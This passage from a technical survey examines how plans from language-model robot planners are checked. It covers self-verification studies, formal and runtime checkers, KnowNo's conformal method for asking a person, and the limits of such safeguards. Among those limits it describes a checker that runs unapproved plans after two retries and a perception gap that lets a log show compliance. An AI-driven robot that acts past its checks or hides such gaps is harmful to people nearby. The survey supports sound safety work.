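Grigorev and colleagues tested the system on household plans written by small language models, with Claude as the judge. The full system left an average of 9.5 ordering errors per plan, compared with 9.8 without the translation into logic and 16.5 without the language model's review, so nearly all the improvement came from that review. Each plan was still missing about ten necessary actions. These counts are a poor measure of untaught behaviour because they come from comparing each plan with a reference plan, so a workable plan that nobody expected would also count as full of errors.

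Early evidence suggested that language models were bad at checking plans. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 judge 500 plans for Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks. It was right 71.8% of the time and accepted 18.6% of the faulty plans. When GPT-4 revised its own plans using its own criticism, it solved 55 out of 100 puzzles, up from 40. It solved 87 when a conventional plan checker pointed out the first error, and 72 when it was simply asked again, up to 25 times, until the checker accepted an answer. On a graph-colouring puzzle, self-criticism reduced the score from 16 to 2, because the model kept rejecting correct answers.

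Newer results are much better. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's Blocksworld score from 49.8% to 89.3% using only the model's own criticism and a vote among five judgements. A perfect checker in the same loop would have given 91.5%. The prompt told the model to check each action's preconditions in turn and write down the resulting state. On a version with up to seven blocks, this raised the score from about 56% to 79.5%, while a prompt without these instructions reached only 57.5%. Accepting faulty plans remained the most common error.

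Ramani and colleagues then compared direct judgement with formal checking. GPT-5 judged plans correctly 99.6% of the time. When it instead wrote a formal model of each plan for NuSMV to check, the verdicts were correct 95.9% of the time, excluding the 6.9% of cases where its output was unusable. Counting those cases as failures lowers the figure to about 89%. The model checker worked correctly, so the errors must have come from translating the plans into formal models.

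The 2024 finding therefore no longer holds for strong models on puzzles whose rules are in the prompt. A kitchen doesn't come with a complete list of rules, and models are less reliable when they judge recordings of robots. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a vision-language model judged which of two robot attempts was better for 500 pairs. It was right 70.8% of the time with whole-number scores and 87.4% with a finer scoring method, compared with 50% for guessing.

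GPT-5's 99.6% success rate as a judge was measured on one type of problem, whereas a model checker covers every sequence in its model, however strange the plan. It therefore makes sense to use a language model to look for missing steps and poor ideas, and a conventional checker for the few rules that the robot must never break.

### Checking each action as the robot works

Planners that choose one movement at a time, as GPT-6 Astra does, never write a complete plan, but software can still check each action before the motors receive it. This works for rules about what must never happen, because the software can block any action that would break them. If a rule says the robot must eventually close the refrigerator, the software can't detect a violation while the robot is still running, because the robot might still close it. The developer needs to give such rules a deadline, such as two minutes.

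*SAGE* (2026) describes a checker of this kind that uses no language model. It keeps a symbolic record of the scene and blocks actions whose preconditions aren't met, such as putting something into a closed container. It blocked 206 actions across four language models and 38 tasks. In a separate test with simulated household tasks, it removed redundant steps but didn't increase the share of plans that reached the right goal. The checker will allow a robot to fetch the wrong drink if each step is valid.

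Somebody has to write the preconditions, which is a problem if the planner comes up with an action nobody described. *As Expected?* by Zhu and colleagues tests a method that avoids this work by having the planner predict the result of each action. For text, the method converts the prediction and the observation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and requires a similarity of at least 0.6. For images, a vision-language model decides whether the two match. The method doesn't check actions whose results can't be predicted, such as looking around.

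The verdicts were compared with 300 hand-labelled examples from each benchmark. Precision and recall, two measures of accuracy, were 96% or higher for text but only 89% and 87% for images. In one simulated household task, the planner predicted that the robot would pick up a pear from the left counter. The next image showed no pear, so the software cancelled the drive to the sofa and requested a new plan. In the tests with images, only 29% of the checked actions turned out as predicted.

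This check comes after the action, so it can't prevent a mistake such as dropping a plate. *Verify2Act* (2026) checks the plan before the robot starts. A learned model of the world estimates where the plan will lead, and a critic accepts or rejects the plan. But if the critic still hasn't accepted a plan after two rounds of replanning, the robot carries it out anyway. A developer who relies on such a check to prevent harm would need to change that last step.

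### When to ask a person

Some instructions are too ambiguous for any rule to resolve. If a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, the robot should probably ask which one. KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*, uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, ε, and the method sets the threshold for asking.

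The language model first writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is right, which gives a probability for each option. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so the developer calibrates them on n example situations for which people have labelled the right action. For each example, the score is:

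score = 1 − the model's probability for the right action

A high score means that the model gave the right action little chance. The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes as the threshold, q, the one at position:

⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, the value inside them is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so q is the 341st smallest score. In a new situation, the planner keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

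Suppose q is 0.80, so the planner keeps options with a probability of at least 0.20. The numbers here are invented:

| Option | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Metal bowl | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| The other three together | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Result | Two options remain, so the robot asks | One option remains, so the robot acts |

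If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions when all the scores are sorted. In 341 of those positions, the score is no higher than q, so the right action stays in the set. The chance of this is at least 341 ÷ 401, or just over 85%. If the person then answers correctly, the robot chooses the right action at least 85% of the time.

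This figure is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might collect. The true rate for a given set could be lower, and for about one set in a hundred it would be below 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter threshold that gives 99% confidence that the figure holds for the set they have. For 400 examples, that means using roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st, so the robot asks for help more often.

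Tasks with several steps need another change, because the chance of at least one error grows with every step. For each example task, Ren and colleagues find the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. They calibrate on these values, so the guarantee applies to the whole task.

KnowNo ran on two real robots, an arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences and a mobile robot that handled objects in an office kitchen.

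| | Toy food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Right plan, no help | 41% | 62% |
| Right plan, with KnowNo | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed, with KnowNo | 74% | 76% |
| Trials in which the robot asked | 92% | 67% |

The plans met the target in both cases, but only 76% of the kitchen tasks succeeded. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the text describes the objects correctly, the robot can carry out what it chooses, and the person answers honestly.

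The guarantee also holds for a poor model, but the robot asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5 as the planner, the kitchen plans were still right 87% of the time, but the planner asked for help in 86% of cases. A robot that always asked would also satisfy the guarantee, so developers should report how often their robots ask. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes a way to train the planner so that fewer options remain and the robot asks less.

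### What happens in a new situation

The proof depends on the new situation resembling the calibration examples, and untaught behaviour tends to arise when the two differ. Suppose the arm could lift every block in the calibration examples. After a failed lift, "try again" would nearly always be right, and the model might reasonably give it a probability of 0.95. If the robot then meets a block that is too heavy, the model still gives "try again" 0.95, so no other option remains and the robot keeps trying without asking for help.

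The average success rate can hide this. If 10% of a household's requests are unlike anything in the calibration set, and the robot gets 30% of those right, its overall rate falls only from 85% to about 80%. The problem can exist even when the mix of requests hasn't changed since calibration. If 5% of the calibration examples were impossible requests, the robot could get all of them wrong and still meet an 85% target.

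A developer can reduce this second problem by calibrating separately on impossible requests, so that those requests have their own guarantee. For the first problem, a developer can use robust versions of conformal prediction, which keep more options to allow for a limited amount of change. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies this idea to planning. But developers still have to decide how much change to allow for, and they can't collect examples of situations they haven't thought of. KnowNo's guarantee is useful for routine ambiguity but offers little protection against a confident mistake in an unfamiliar scene, where a fixed rule such as "halt after a stop command" still applies.

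### Wrong translations, missed objects and unwritten rules

Fixed rules also have gaps, some of which come from translation into logic. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan. Even careful readers can miss a subtle error in a rule. The VASO rule for a clear path requires the robot to move at some point, so a robot that drives one metre and then stops forever satisfies it. Putting the "always" operator, G, in front of the rule would require the robot to move again each time the path clears.

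*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) reduces such errors by applying conformal prediction to the translation, so that users can set the share of instructions it should get right. This again assumes that new instructions resemble the old ones. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) checks for contradictions between the planner's steps and the formula, which catches an error in one of them but not an error that appears in both. For important rules, it is probably best to have a person write the formula once and try it on short sequences like the ones above.

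Perception errors are harder to guard against. The rule G(person observed → X stop) refers to what the camera software detects. If the software misses a child behind a chair, the robot can drive on without breaking the rule, and the log will show full compliance. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) treats keeping the robot's internal picture of the world accurate as a separate condition for trust, alongside understanding the request and taking actions that produce the intended effects. One system in the dissertation updates a three-dimensional model of the scene after each task, so that the next plan doesn't rely on an outdated one. A bumper that cuts power on contact is a cruder safeguard, but it doesn't need a model of the scene.

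Finally, a checker can enforce only the rules it has. Developers can take some from existing standards. SafeGate, which *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) tests on 230 tasks, draws on international safety standards for personal care robots and machinery. Software can also learn rules from recorded demonstrations. *EvoPlan* (2026) extracts a temporal-logic rule for a robot's movement this way, and the planned path must satisfy that rule before the robot sets off. A learned rule reflects the situations in the recordings, so it is less useful in new ones, much as with KnowNo.

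A rule can also be incomplete. A robot frying an egg can follow a rule to halt at the next step when somebody calls "stop" and still leave the burner on.
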